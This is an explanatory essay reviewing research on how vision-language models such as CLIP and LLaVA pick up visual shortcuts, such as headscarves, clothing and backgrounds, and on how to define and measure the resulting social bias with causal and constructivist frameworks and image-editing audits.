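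Size is one thing that makes a feature in a picture more available. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. It favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the class better. They found something similar with Waterbirds, a standard test set of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. The classifier relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. It identified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

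Many social signifiers look highly available by this measure, although this is an inference from experiments with shapes and birds, since Hermann and colleagues didn't vary clothing. A headscarf can take up a large part of a portrait, often in a single colour, and a run-down street can fill most of the frame, while a rosary may cover only a few dozen pixels. The face has no special status for an image encoder at the start of training, although people tend to regard it as the main part of a portrait.

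Predictivity and availability aren't fully independent either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the right label and found that its availability rose with the correlation. If this holds for captions, writers who mention religion mostly when they see a headscarf make the headscarf both a better predictor of religious terms and easier to learn.

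### Simple rules and large collections

An older name for part of this behaviour is simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines it as neural networks' tendency, present even before training, to prefer simple functions. This often helps, because simple rules tend to work on new data, but it does harm when the simplest rule that works on the training data is the wrong one.

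Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up a simple rule for a better one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule, in bits, is

cost = length of the rule + N × (extra bits per example due to the rule's inaccuracy)

where N is the number of examples. The length of the rule counts once, while the cost of its errors grows with the data. With few examples, a short and crude rule is cheapest. With many, a longer and more accurate rule pays for itself.

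The headscarf example illustrates this if the label is the presence of the word "Muslim". Distinguishing nuns from covered Muslims would save about 0.014 bits per pair. If describing the extra evidence (the habit, the rosary, the convent) takes 1,000 bits, the crude rule wins with 10,000 pairs, because the saving is only 138 bits. The better rule becomes worthwhile at about 73,000 pairs. CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, so by this estimate scale alone might solve the problem.

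That calculation assumes that the larger collection contains the same proportion of counterexamples. If a filter left only 10 of every 100 covered non-Muslims in the data, the better rule would need about seven times as many pairs to become worthwhile. The 1,000 bits is an invented figure, so the calculation doesn't show where real models stand, but it does show that removing counterexamples such as nuns and Hindu farmers reduces the benefit of replacing the crude rule.

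According to Marty and colleagues, a very large collection can also create a new problem. With enough examples, the shortest description of the data may use complicated clues about where each example comes from, and these clues can fail somewhere new. Something like this could happen with head coverings in India, which the Pew survey shows are good evidence of religion in the south and almost none in the north. A model trained on enough Indian pictures could learn to recognise the region from the buildings and adjust what it infers from a headscarf. The model would be more accurate across India, but it could go badly wrong in a country that the training data hardly covers.

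To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the proper clue, its colour was an easy shortcut, and a set of watermarks were reliable clues but laborious to memorise. As the training data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. The test was small and used labelled pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about a model that learns from hundreds of millions of captions.

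### What happens when a contrastive model gets an easy cue

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive training directly. The researchers placed a row of digits at the top of ordinary captioned photographs and added the same digits to the end of each caption. The number was unrelated to the scene but unique to each picture and its captions, so a model could match them using the number alone. The original picture and text were still there, so the added digits should not have harmed a model that learned everything useful.

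The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models matched pictures and captions perfectly when the numbers were present. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero. CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning, so the training had suppressed features that CLIP already had.

Putting the numbers only in the images, or only in the captions, did almost no harm. A cue can lower a contrastive loss only if it appears in both the image and the caption. This suggests that signifiers are likely to become shortcuts when captions often contain a related word, as they do for headscarves. If captions never hinted at who wears a certain kind of shoe, this type of training would give a model no reason to connect the shoe with a group.

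A headscarf is a much weaker cue than a unique number, which limits the comparison. Bleeker and colleagues also tested numbers shared by several pairs, and the damage shrank as the numbers became less informative. A headscarf that is either present or absent carries at most one bit of information. In a batch of 32,768 pairs with the invented proportions, about 655 captions would contain the word "Muslim". The model would still have to find the right one, so training would push it to learn other details, such as a market stall or a red coat. But those details might have nothing to do with religion, and learning them wouldn't necessarily correct the label for the nun.

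*Whence the Voice?* (2026), a theoretical paper on sound and video, describes a similar suppression in a contrastive model that learns to find the sources of two sounds in a scene. The source that matches better at the start of training receives most of the learning signal, leaving little for the other. Part of this effect comes from a thresholding step in the model's design, so it would probably be weaker in CLIP.

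### A formal definition

The definition of a shortcut in the first section concerned a rule that fails when a correlation breaks. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give a mathematical definition for models that relate images and text. Let v be the vector of an image, u the vector of its caption and u_s the vector of a feature that the caption leaves out, such as a land background in a picture whose caption mentions only a land bird. The model has a "multimodal spurious bias" if

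p(v|u) ≈ p(v|u, u_s) and p(u|v) ≈ p(u|v, u_s)

Giving the model the feature would not change its estimates, because they are already based on the feature being present. Ye and colleagues connect this with two further conditions, p(u_s|u) ≈ 1 and p(u_s|v) ≈ 1. For the headscarf, the first condition would mean that a model given the word "Muslim" assigns a headscarf a probability close to 1.

These further conditions are needed because the two equations alone would also hold for a feature that the model ignored completely, since telling the model about that feature would change nothing. A probability close to 1 describes an extreme case. In the invented collection, 75% of the pictures captioned "Muslim" show a headscarf, and a model could overrate the headscarf considerably without meeting the definition.

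Ye and colleagues also prove that such a model will prefer the wrong label for an image that breaks the pattern. If "land bird" implies a land background, the model will label a water bird photographed on land as a land bird. However, the proof assumes that the correct label has a probability close to zero, which is almost the same as assuming the result. Tests of real models are better evidence. On Waterbirds, a large version of CLIP was right 88.6% of the time overall, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst, was only 27.6%.

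SAGE is meant to reduce the problem without retraining. It tries several wordings of the labels on each image and keeps those that produce the widest gap between the highest and lowest scores. The idea is that a wording affected by the background tends to produce similar scores for the right and wrong labels.

### Looking inside CLIP

The earliest hints about people came from examining CLIP's internal units. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described single units that responded to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name, including one for Spider-Man. Another unit, which responded to the Middle East, was also associated with terrorism.

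PMI gives a reason to expect units like these. The ideal score depends only on which captions go with an image, so a photograph and a drawing with the same captions should get similar vectors even if they look quite different. Pictures of two groups of people should likewise get similar vectors if their captions are similar. The limited length of the vectors may strengthen this effect, because CLIP can't store a separate score for every pair of image and caption. An association between "Muslim" and "terrorism" that it learned from some pictures could therefore raise the score of "terrorism" for others, such as a photograph of a woman in a headscarf, even if no caption ever linked headscarves with violence.

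The first section's map of religions and nationalities, where pictures for Islam overlapped with those for Arab nationality, comes from *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023). They searched Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords per group, had annotators remove unsuitable results, and kept 250 pictures for each group. The words CLIP associated most strongly with the pictures for Islam included "terrorist" and "oppression" but also "compassionate" and "virtuous". For Christianity they included "saint" and "blessing", and for Arab nationality the strongest was "terrorist".

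The t-SNE map shows that CLIP separates pictures that Flickr users tagged with different religions, which is not the same as separating believers. People who tag a photograph "Islam" have probably photographed something recognisable, such as a mosque or a headscarf. The t-SNE method also tends to make clusters look more distinct than they are. The map is consistent with CLIP grouping people by visible signs, but it can't show which signs CLIP uses.

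Later studies, mostly using pictures of birds, have traced the reliance on particular features more closely. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) mapped CLIP's vectors for Waterbirds in the same way and found that the pictures separated by background, not by type of bird. Maps of which pixels influenced the output often highlighted the background too. A stronger test is to remove the suspect feature and see what changes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) divided CLIP's vectors into 50 components and deleted those that corresponded to backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 22.6%, which is strong evidence that CLIP had been using the backgrounds.

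*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) traced such associations to individual attention heads, the parts of an image encoder that combine information from different places in a picture. The final image vector is largely a sum of contributions from these heads, so the researchers could calculate how much each head added to a label's score. They took pictures that break the usual pattern, such as a water bird on land, and compared those CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads that contributed more to the wrong answers probably encoded the background. When the researchers replaced each of these heads' output with its average, so that it no longer varied from picture to picture, CLIP did better on the difficult groups.

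Yeo and colleagues applied the same method to gender and occupation, using generated pictures of men and women in 177 jobs. This work is more relevant to social bias than the bird studies, but it still doesn't isolate a signifier, because a picture of a woman can differ from one of a man in hair, clothes and face at once.

Researchers disagree about how prone CLIP is to shortcuts compared with ordinary image classifiers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of animals in their usual surroundings and in plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models did noticeably worse on the unusual ones, and classifiers trained on ImageNet could be more robust. Earlier comparisons had favoured CLIP, but their test pictures targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. However, *From What to How* (2025), which used a different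 test, found CLIP less vulnerable than simple classifiers to misleading visual correlations, although more vulnerable to ambiguous words and to writing in the picture.

Part of the disagreement may come from how these tests work. A polar bear on grass may be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the grass, such as its pose or the lighting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises the animal photographs as too coarsely sorted to show how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. Its method covers one region of a picture at a time and measures how the output changes. A similar test on photographs of people could cover only the headscarf, then only the face, and compare how much each changes the score for "Muslim".

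### How generative models inherit the image encoder

A generative model such as LLaVA starts with CLIP's image encoder, which contrastive training has already shaped. The developers then train the language model and the small network that connects it to the encoder on questions and answers about pictures. If CLIP gives a nun and a covered Muslim woman nearly the same vectors, the language model has little visual information to tell them apart, even if its training text included a lot about convents.

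Qu and Xie tested whether co-occurrence in CLIP's training captions still mattered after these extra steps by building a version of LLaVA on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. On two standard sets of questions about pictures, accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher when the words in the question and answer had the highest PMI than when they had the lowest. The pattern was almost the same with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, so different web collections probably contain similar associations. Some of the effect may come from the language model, since words that often occur together in captions often do so in other text too.

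The language model learns its own associations from books, news and websites, such as GPT-3's link between Muslims and violence. The same unfavourable description of a woman in a headscarf by a generative model could therefore have at least two causes. The image encoder might place her picture close to words about conflict. Or it might convey only "woman, headscarf, street", and the language model might add the religion and then the stereotype.

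The wording of a question can add to the effect. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI. "Is the woman in the headscarf Muslim?" is one such question. They tested only questions whose correct answer was "yes", where the tendency improves accuracy. They suspect the model would also say "yes" when the picture shows otherwise, but testing that would require questions whose correct answer is "no", such as the same question about the nun.

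## What is a shortcut if the category is socially constructed?

A photograph of a woman in a headscarf doesn't show whether she is Muslim. A network that mislabels a water bird because of the land behind it could have used the bird itself, but religion, ethnicity and class may have no such core visual feature. Without cues such as a headscarf, a rosary or a convent wall, a picture of a face doesn't show the person's religion.

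This causes two problems for the argument about shortcuts. If no proper feature exists, it seems unfair to fault a model for not using it. And if wearing a headscarf is part of what makes people regard someone as Muslim, the headscarf may help define the category rather than just serve as a proxy for it.

### Signs as parts of a category

Social scientists who study discrimination have a similar problem, because they cannot randomly assign people a race the way a drug trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements that researchers can study separately. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Researchers can then show people a racial cue and measure how they respond, or compare members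 of the same group who differ in one changeable element. On this view, a signifier is one of the elements that make up race, and race has no core separate from them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that a social category can be separated so easily from the features associated with it. They distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes first. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Their main example is Catholicism, which is partly made up of Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and the role of the Pope. If all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. So it makes little sense to ask how being Catholic affects people's prospects apart from Mass,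 the Pope and the resurrection.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to sex, using a case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women tended to apply to more competitive ones. The usual causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate, and measures any effect of sex that remains when department is held constant. They reply that "math is a male-y thing," meaning that the pattern of who applies where is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman.

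They contrast this with attached earlobes. An admissions officer might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't add to a wider pattern, since attached earlobes have no social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and expected to be bad at it, the same rejection would be the kind of discrimination that worries us. A headscarf is like attached earlobes in that imagined society, because it already affects how strangers treat the wearer. A model that misjudges women in headscarves therefore adds to an existing pattern.

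But the constructivist argument doesn't make the headscarf rule correct. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish what makes up a social category from who belongs to it. They accept that someone can be Catholic while rejecting the Pope and skipping Mass. Similarly, the headscarf may be part of what "Muslim" means in a society even though many Muslim women there never wear one. A model that labels individuals by the headscarf uses what may be part of the category's meaning as a test of who belongs to it.

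### Signs as separate variables

Causal accounts of discrimination start by keeping the category and its signs apart. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, write A for a protected attribute such as gender or religion, P for a proxy such as a name or a visual feature, and R for a model's prediction. Their reason is partly practical, since an experimenter can change a name but not a person's gender. A proxy in their framework is any variable that A influences and that the analyst decides should not affect the prediction. A model shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

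Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means someone sets the proxy to a value instead of observing it. Editing a headscarf into a photograph comes close to this. Comparing photographs of women who do and don't wear one is different, because the women may also differ in age, dress and surroundings.

A simple example from Kilbertus and colleagues explains why hiding a sign from a model may not remove its influence. Suppose religion affects whether a woman wears a headscarf (P), and both affect some other feature (X), such as how modest her outfit looks. The model adds up the two features with weights λ_P and λ_X:

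P = α_P A + N_P

X = α_X A + βP + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

The α's and β are the strengths of the influences, and the N's are everything else that affects P and X. If an experimenter sets P to p, the prediction becomes

R = (λ_P + λ_X β) p + λ_X (α_X A + N_X)

The headscarf has no overall effect only if λ_P = −λ_X β. With invented values of β = 0.5 and λ_X = 2, a model that gives the headscarf no direct weight (λ_P = 0) would add 1 to the score of every woman wearing one, because the headscarf makes her outfit look more modest. A weight of −1 on the headscarf would cancel this, so the model must detect the headscarf to remove the bias.

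The definition still allows religion to affect this prediction through X. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, which forbids any influence of A on R unless it passes through a variable that the analyst accepts as a justification, such as choice of department at Berkeley. They prove that observed data alone can't, in general, show whether a model meets this standard, because two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same statistics. Someone therefore has to argue for one of the explanations.

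Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the separation this approach depends on, because it implies that religion would keep its meaning if all its signs changed. Their objection still allows experiments on models. They agree that an experimenter can present a decision-maker with a Catholic who doesn't attend Mass, and a researcher can likewise remove a headscarf from a photograph and record how the model's answer changes. They would dispute that this change measures the effect of the cloth alone, separate from Islam. The model learned about headscarves from captions written by people for whom headscarves have a meaning, so the edit measures the combined effect of the sign and its meaning, which is the effect that matters for a study of stereotypes.

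Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to reconcile the two accounts. They use the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it did so because the object was red and that it did so because the object was crimson, but redness isn't an extra cause alongside crimson. In the same way, they treat race as a coarse description of finer facts about a person, such as appearance, ancestry and social position. Changing someone's race in a causal model means changing some of those facts.

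This works only if different ways of making the coarse change have the same effect. Changing an object from red to blue could mean changing it from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise, and the bird should stop pecking either way. Mossé and colleagues call this requirement causal consistency. They allow it to hold approximately, since perfect consistency is a demanding standard.

The condition suggests a way to distinguish two of the links described in the first section, from category to trait and from sign to trait. An experimenter could make a woman look less likely to be Muslim by removing her headscarf, giving her a rosary or replacing the mosque behind her with a town hall. If each edit raised a model's score for "trustworthy" by an amount that matched the drop in its score for "Muslim", the effect could reasonably be attributed to perceived religion. If only removing the headscarf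 changed the "trustworthy" score, the effect would be due to the headscarf itself.

Constructionists disagree about which facts make someone a member of a race. "Thin" constructionists hold that membership depends only on appearance and ancestry, though the reasons these matter are social. "Thick" constructionists add social facts such as work and housing, so a run-down street would sometimes be part of the category. One worry about the thick view is that people could then change their race by moving to another neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues reply that a fact can help make up a category without being enough on its own to change a person's membership.

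### Three questions about one photograph

The idea of a shortcut still makes sense for socially constructed categories, because it requires a standard for the right answer, not a core visual feature that the model should have used instead. That standard depends on the question being asked.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that "race" can mean how people describe themselves, which box they tick on a form, how others see them, how they think others see them, or physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. These can differ for the same person. In 1960, the US census switched from having interviewers record people's race to asking people to identify their own. Researchers don't always know which of these their data records. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether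 defendants will reoffend, and a journalist who worked on the original analysis told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified defendants by race.

For a photograph of a woman in a headscarf, three questions matter most.

Whether people would take a woman in a picture for a Muslim depends on the observers, who judge partly by her headscarf. A model that relies on the headscarf may therefore be right, even about a nun, if most observers would make the same mistake. It takes a shortcut if it uses the headscarf where people would have noticed the nun's rosary, or if it applies the habits of observers in one country to pictures from another. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend studying perceptions instead of actual traits. This is often the right approach to discrimination, since a shopkeeper or border guard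 reacts to what he thinks he sees.

If the question is whether a woman is a Muslim by her own account, her headscarf is evidence that can mislead. By the definition in the previous section, a model takes a shortcut if it gives the headscarf more weight than its reliability justifies. The best possible answer will often be an uncertain one. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a test set of 32,000 pictures built at Meta, allows for this. Its annotators recorded "perceived gender presentation", because a picture can't establish a person's gender, and they could mark an attribute as impossible to determine.

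**Is she honest?** Neither the headscarf nor her religion is a good reason for an answer, even if the model identifies her religion correctly, and probably nothing else in the picture is either. The term "shortcut" fits less well here because there is no sound method for the model to bypass. A rule linking headscarves with dishonesty or crime could still help a model match pictures with captions, because web data associates some groups with words about crime, but it would fail as a judgment of the woman.

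These differences affect how to interpret an experiment that removes the headscarf from the picture. The model's estimate of the probability that people would take her for a Muslim should usually fall. Its estimate of the probability that she is one should fall only to the extent that headscarves indicate religion where she lives. Its estimate of her honesty shouldn't change. The criterion of Kilbertus and colleagues, which requires the prediction to stay the same, is a good standard for honesty but too strict for the other two questions.

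The boundary between the first question and the third is less clear for people than this suggests. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people there a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. If she has a pointy hat and a warty nose, they see a witch casting a spell, rather than a woman with a stick who also happens to be a witch. Perceptions of race may work similarly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which people were more likely to regard a shove as violent when the man doing it was Black.

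In one study, people were more likely to categorise someone as Black if the person wore low-status clothing, and as White if the clothing was high-status. A model that predicted perceived race perfectly would have to reproduce this effect. Its output would accurately describe what observers think, but anyone who mistook it for a fact about the person would be adopting the observers' bias.

### People use the same cues

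One could object that people judge strangers by their clothes all the time, often correctly, so there is nothing wrong with a model doing the same. Evidence does suggest that people give clothing a lot of weight. In *Generalized People Diversity*, a Google study, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) showed annotators sets of three photographs and asked which person was most different from the other two. In 12 sets, one person wore a hijab and two wore Western clothes, and annotators consistently chose the one in the hijab.

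Two further sets each showed two women with the same skin tone, one of them in a hijab, and a third woman with a different skin tone and no hijab. Four annotators judged each set, and the woman in the hijab received seven of the eight votes. In another 100 sets without hijabs, one person differed in gender expression and another in skin tone. Annotators chose the person who differed in gender expression 81 times and the one who differed in skin tone 11 times.

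Eight votes on two sets of pictures are weak evidence that a hijab matters more than skin tone. All eight annotators were in Brazil, India, Ghana or the Philippines, where Muslims are a minority. Annotators in Cairo might have found a bareheaded woman the odd one out. The eight annotators also judged how different the people were, not what religion they had. Still, the result makes it plausible that caption writers notice headscarves more than many other features.

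People agree only moderately when they have to name a category. In the study of LAION-400M described earlier, Girrbach and colleagues compared their two annotators' labels for perceived race or ethnicity using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two annotators scored 0.654, which would mean they agreed on about 70% of the pictures if all eight labels (seven groups and "unclear") were equally common. White, Latino and Middle Eastern people were often confused with one another, as were East and Southeast Asians.

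Agreement was probably higher than it would be for random pictures, because Girrbach and colleagues chose the pictures using their classifier's labels. So even for perceived race, where the observers' opinion is the standard, many pictures have no single right answer. High agreement also wouldn't prove that the labels match how people identify, since two observers can make the same mistake.

The stronger part of the objection is that some cues are informative. Wasow and Sen (2025) report in their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, that about 90% of people named Washington are Black and 98% of people named Yoder are White. A general ban on using such cues would make a model worse at estimating how people identify.

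But a cue can be informative about a group and still be a poor basis for a conclusion about one person. About 75% of people named Jefferson are Black, so a rule that labelled all of them Black would be wrong about one in four. The Indian survey figures from the first section provide another example. We assume here that the ratio of Muslim to Hindu women is the same everywhere as it is among Indian adults nationally, 13 to 81, and we ignore other religions. The probability that a woman is Muslim is then 14% before we know whether she covers her head. If she is from the south and covers it, the probability nearly triples to 38%, but she is still more likely to be Hindu. If she is from the north and covers it, the probability stays at 14%.

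How much skin colour matters also depends on the place. According to Wasow and Sen, skin tone explains more of the economic variation in Haiti than ethnic or racial categories do, because most people there identify as Black. In Guatemala, where the population is more evenly divided between Indigenous and Mestizo people, the categories matter more. A model with one fixed rule for skin tone would be wrong in at least one of the two countries.

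The errors are also unevenly distributed. If a security firm used the headscarf rule to decide which women to question, every woman it wrongly took for a Muslim would be wearing a headscarf. A search for pictures of Muslim women using the same rule would leave out those with uncovered hair. Human observers make such mistakes too, but they disagree fairly often, and they can ask the woman her religion. A widely used model may make the same mistake about the same woman wherever she encounters it.

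Someone with a good reason to estimate religion can still use a headscarf as evidence. But we can't conclude that a model is right just because people make the same judgment. For questions about honesty, people's use of the same cues doesn't justify the model's answers at all, because the model's bias may have come from their judgments.

### The cost of ignoring signs

Ignoring cultural signs isn't a neutral solution either, since they often matter to the people who wear them. Developers of image search often try to make results more diverse by varying only skin tone and perceived gender. When Srinivasan and colleagues searched for "bride", this method returned a Black bride surrounded by her wedding party, apparently in part because the picture included more men. Their own method uses a much wider range of descriptions of people, along with human judgments of how different people look from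 one another. It returned a bride in traditional Chinese dress and another in a wheelchair.

They then had annotators compare each method's results for many queries with the original, undiversified results. In a collection of pictures of occupations, the share of queries whose results were judged more diverse exceeded the share judged less diverse by 57 percentage points for the new method and 31 points for the method based on skin tone and gender. In a collection with a greater variety of people, the differences were 54 and 42 points. A search engine that couldn't use clothing would probably miss some of this variety.

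Leaving racial labels out of a test set avoids mislabelling anyone, but the test then can't directly show whether a model treats people of different races differently. Gustafson and colleagues didn't record race in FACET because they consider it hard to tell from a picture and because wrong labels can cause distress. They recorded skin tone instead and warned against using it as a substitute for race. Hanna and colleagues, by contrast, want researchers to question racial categories but not abandon them, because race affects people's lives even though society created it.

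One compromise is for the model to describe the sign and leave the category open, writing "a woman in a headscarf" without making a claim about her religion. FACET does something similar by recording headscarves as a separate attribute. This is probably the best answer for many uses, but it can remove information that a reader needs. A blind person who asks about a photograph of a funeral may need to know that the family are wearing mourning clothes, which "people dressed in white" would not tell them. Neutral wording can also be hard to find, since "hijab" already implies a religion and "headscarf" describes a nun's veil poorly.

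## Which parts of a person's appearance change a model's judgment?

A model that neutrally describes someone as "a woman in a headscarf" may still rate her as poorer or less honest than it would without the headscarf. One way to check is to compare its answers about women who wear headscarves with its answers about women who don't. But photographs of different people vary in many other ways, any of which could explain a difference in the answers.

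### Why comparing different people is not enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model ignores headscarves. When asked whether a woman is reliable, it answers "yes" for 80% of pictures taken in offices and 60% of those taken in streets. If 30% of the women with headscarves in the test pictures are in offices, and 70% of the women without them are, the model will answer "yes" for 66% of the women with headscarves and 74% of those without. That looks like an eight-point bias against headscarves, although they had no effect on any answer.

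In general,

Pr(answer | group) = Σ_b Pr(answer | group, b) × Pr(b | group)

where b is everything else in the picture. Two groups can get different answers because the model treats them differently in the same surroundings, or because they tend to appear in different surroundings. The total doesn't reveal which.

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict a person's perceived gender from the rest of the picture. They used four photograph collections that serve as tests for gender bias, including versions of COCO and FACET. Given only a list of the objects in the picture, the classifier was right 71% to 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those objects included some clothes, such as the skirt listed in the published example. The classifier was right 58% to 66% of the time with the person blacked out, and 56% to 68%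 with the picture reduced to 64 coloured squares. Brightness barely helped, except in PHASE, where it gave the right answer 60% of the time.

The researchers then edited the photographs in ways that left the person's apparent gender recognisable. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects or blurred the background. For generative models, the bias score was the share of "yes" answers about men minus the share about women, for questions such as "Is this person selfish?" This method comes from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, an audit of 22 open models that tended to attribute more skills and positive traits to women than to men. For contrastive models, Hirota and colleagues searched for phrases such as "A photo of a doctor" and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an even split. In both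 cases they calculated

relative change = 100 × |original score − score after the edit| / |original score|

Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed scores by an average of about 20% for the generative model LLaVA-OneVision and about 17% for a small version of CLIP. Slightly blurring the background changed scores by up to 175% for generative models and 43% for contrastive ones. After this blur, a search for "an unkind person" returned only one of its original top ten pictures. Changing the brightness changed scores by less than 10%, with one exception in PHASE, the only dataset where brightness was a useful clue to gender.

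The edits could even reverse comparisons between models. When the researchers blacked out objects in FACET images, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the generative models to the second most biased. A developer who chose it for its low score would know little about its bias on other pictures.

The percentages are relative to the original score, so the changes are smaller than they sound. If a model answers "yes" two percentage points more often for men, a 175% change means the gap either grows to 5.5 points or reverses to 1.5 points in favour of women. A black rectangle could also affect answers for reasons unrelated to gender, because it is unusual in a photograph. Still, features that predicted gender better tended to cause larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for contrastive ones.

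Hirota and colleagues conclude that these tests measure responses to spurious features instead of gender bias. But a model that uses those features as shortcuts can still be biased against women. If it judges women less favourably because of the objects around them, the bias will persist in practice, because women will often appear with those objects. The tests can't identify which cue is responsible.

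Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to edits, or combining the two as

β = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

where α sets how much instability counts. They would trust a score of 0.05 that shifts by 10% more than a score of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. If the relative change is written as a fraction, the formula gives that ranking only when α is greater than 2, so the analyst's choice of α can decide which model looks better.

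### Editing one feature at a time

To learn which parts of a person's appearance matter, researchers have to edit the person, not just the setting. Kolli and colleagues did this in the study of artificial faces described earlier. Their 500 original faces varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type, and each had a neutral expression and a white background, with no glasses, jewellery, make-up or headwear. They then used an image-editing model to make about 50 versions of each face, adding a beard in one, acne in another and business clothes in a third. They reviewed 90% of the roughly 25,000 pictures, and 98% of those reviewed showed the intended change without obvious faults.

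Six open models then chose between 25 pairs of words, such as "honest" or "fraudulent" and "wealthy" or "poor". Each model answered every question 12 times per picture. The order and lettering of the options varied, so that a habit of choosing option (a) would cancel out. For picture x and word pair i, the score φᵢ(x) is the share of valid answers that picked the favourable word. The shift caused by an edit is

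Δᵢ(x_v) = φᵢ(x_v) − φᵢ(x_b)

where x_b is the original face and x_v the edited one. If a model calls a man wealthy in 9 of 12 answers before the edit and 5 of 12 after it, the shift is −4/12, or about −0.33.

Judging every picture would have taken too much computing, so Kolli and colleagues kept 34 features that were easy to see and to tell apart. That still left 15,726 pictures and about 4.7 million answers per model. These are some of the average shifts over all six models and all 25 word pairs:

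| Edit | Young faces | Middle-aged faces | Elderly faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business clothes | +0.085 | +0.127 | +0.162 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |
| Full beard (men) | +0.069 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| Red lipstick (women) | +0.071 | +0.070 | +0.059 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +0.033 | +0.054 | +0.065 |
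| Messy hair | −0.055 | −0.065 | −0.066 |
| Acne | −0.065 | −0.054 | −0.038 |
| Cap | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.011 |

About 15 of the 34 features account for nearly 80% of the total shift, counting shifts in both directions. If all 34 mattered equally, 15 would account for 44%. Hair colour, freckles and moles made almost no difference. Most of the influential features are things people choose, such as clothes, beards and make-up, although acne is an exception.

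Some features affected men's and women's scores differently. A facial tattoo slightly raised the scores of women's faces and made no significant difference for men's. Several piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011. The average over everyone is close to zero, so an audit that reported only that average would miss both effects.

### How much of the clothing effect is clothing?

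Worn clothes had a larger effect (median shift size 0.167) than business clothes (0.121). Kolli and colleagues compare this with the human tendency to give negative information more weight. They also report that the same outfit raises the scores of elderly faces more than those of young ones.

Switching to full-body pictures for clothing distorts both comparisons, because the shift in scores then includes any effect of posture, build, shoes or the change in framing. Even casual clothes raised the scores of elderly faces by 0.097, more than a beard or glasses did.

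Using casual clothes as the baseline avoids the problem, because those pictures also show the whole body. Business clothes then raise the score by 0.064 for young faces and 0.065 for elderly ones, so the apparent effect of age disappears. Worn clothes lower it by 0.195 for young faces and 0.245 for elderly ones. Averaged over all the faces, worn clothes have about three times the effect of business clothes, instead of 1.4 times. The penalty for worn clothes therefore seems reliable, and the original comparison probably understates how much larger it is than the benefit of business clothes.

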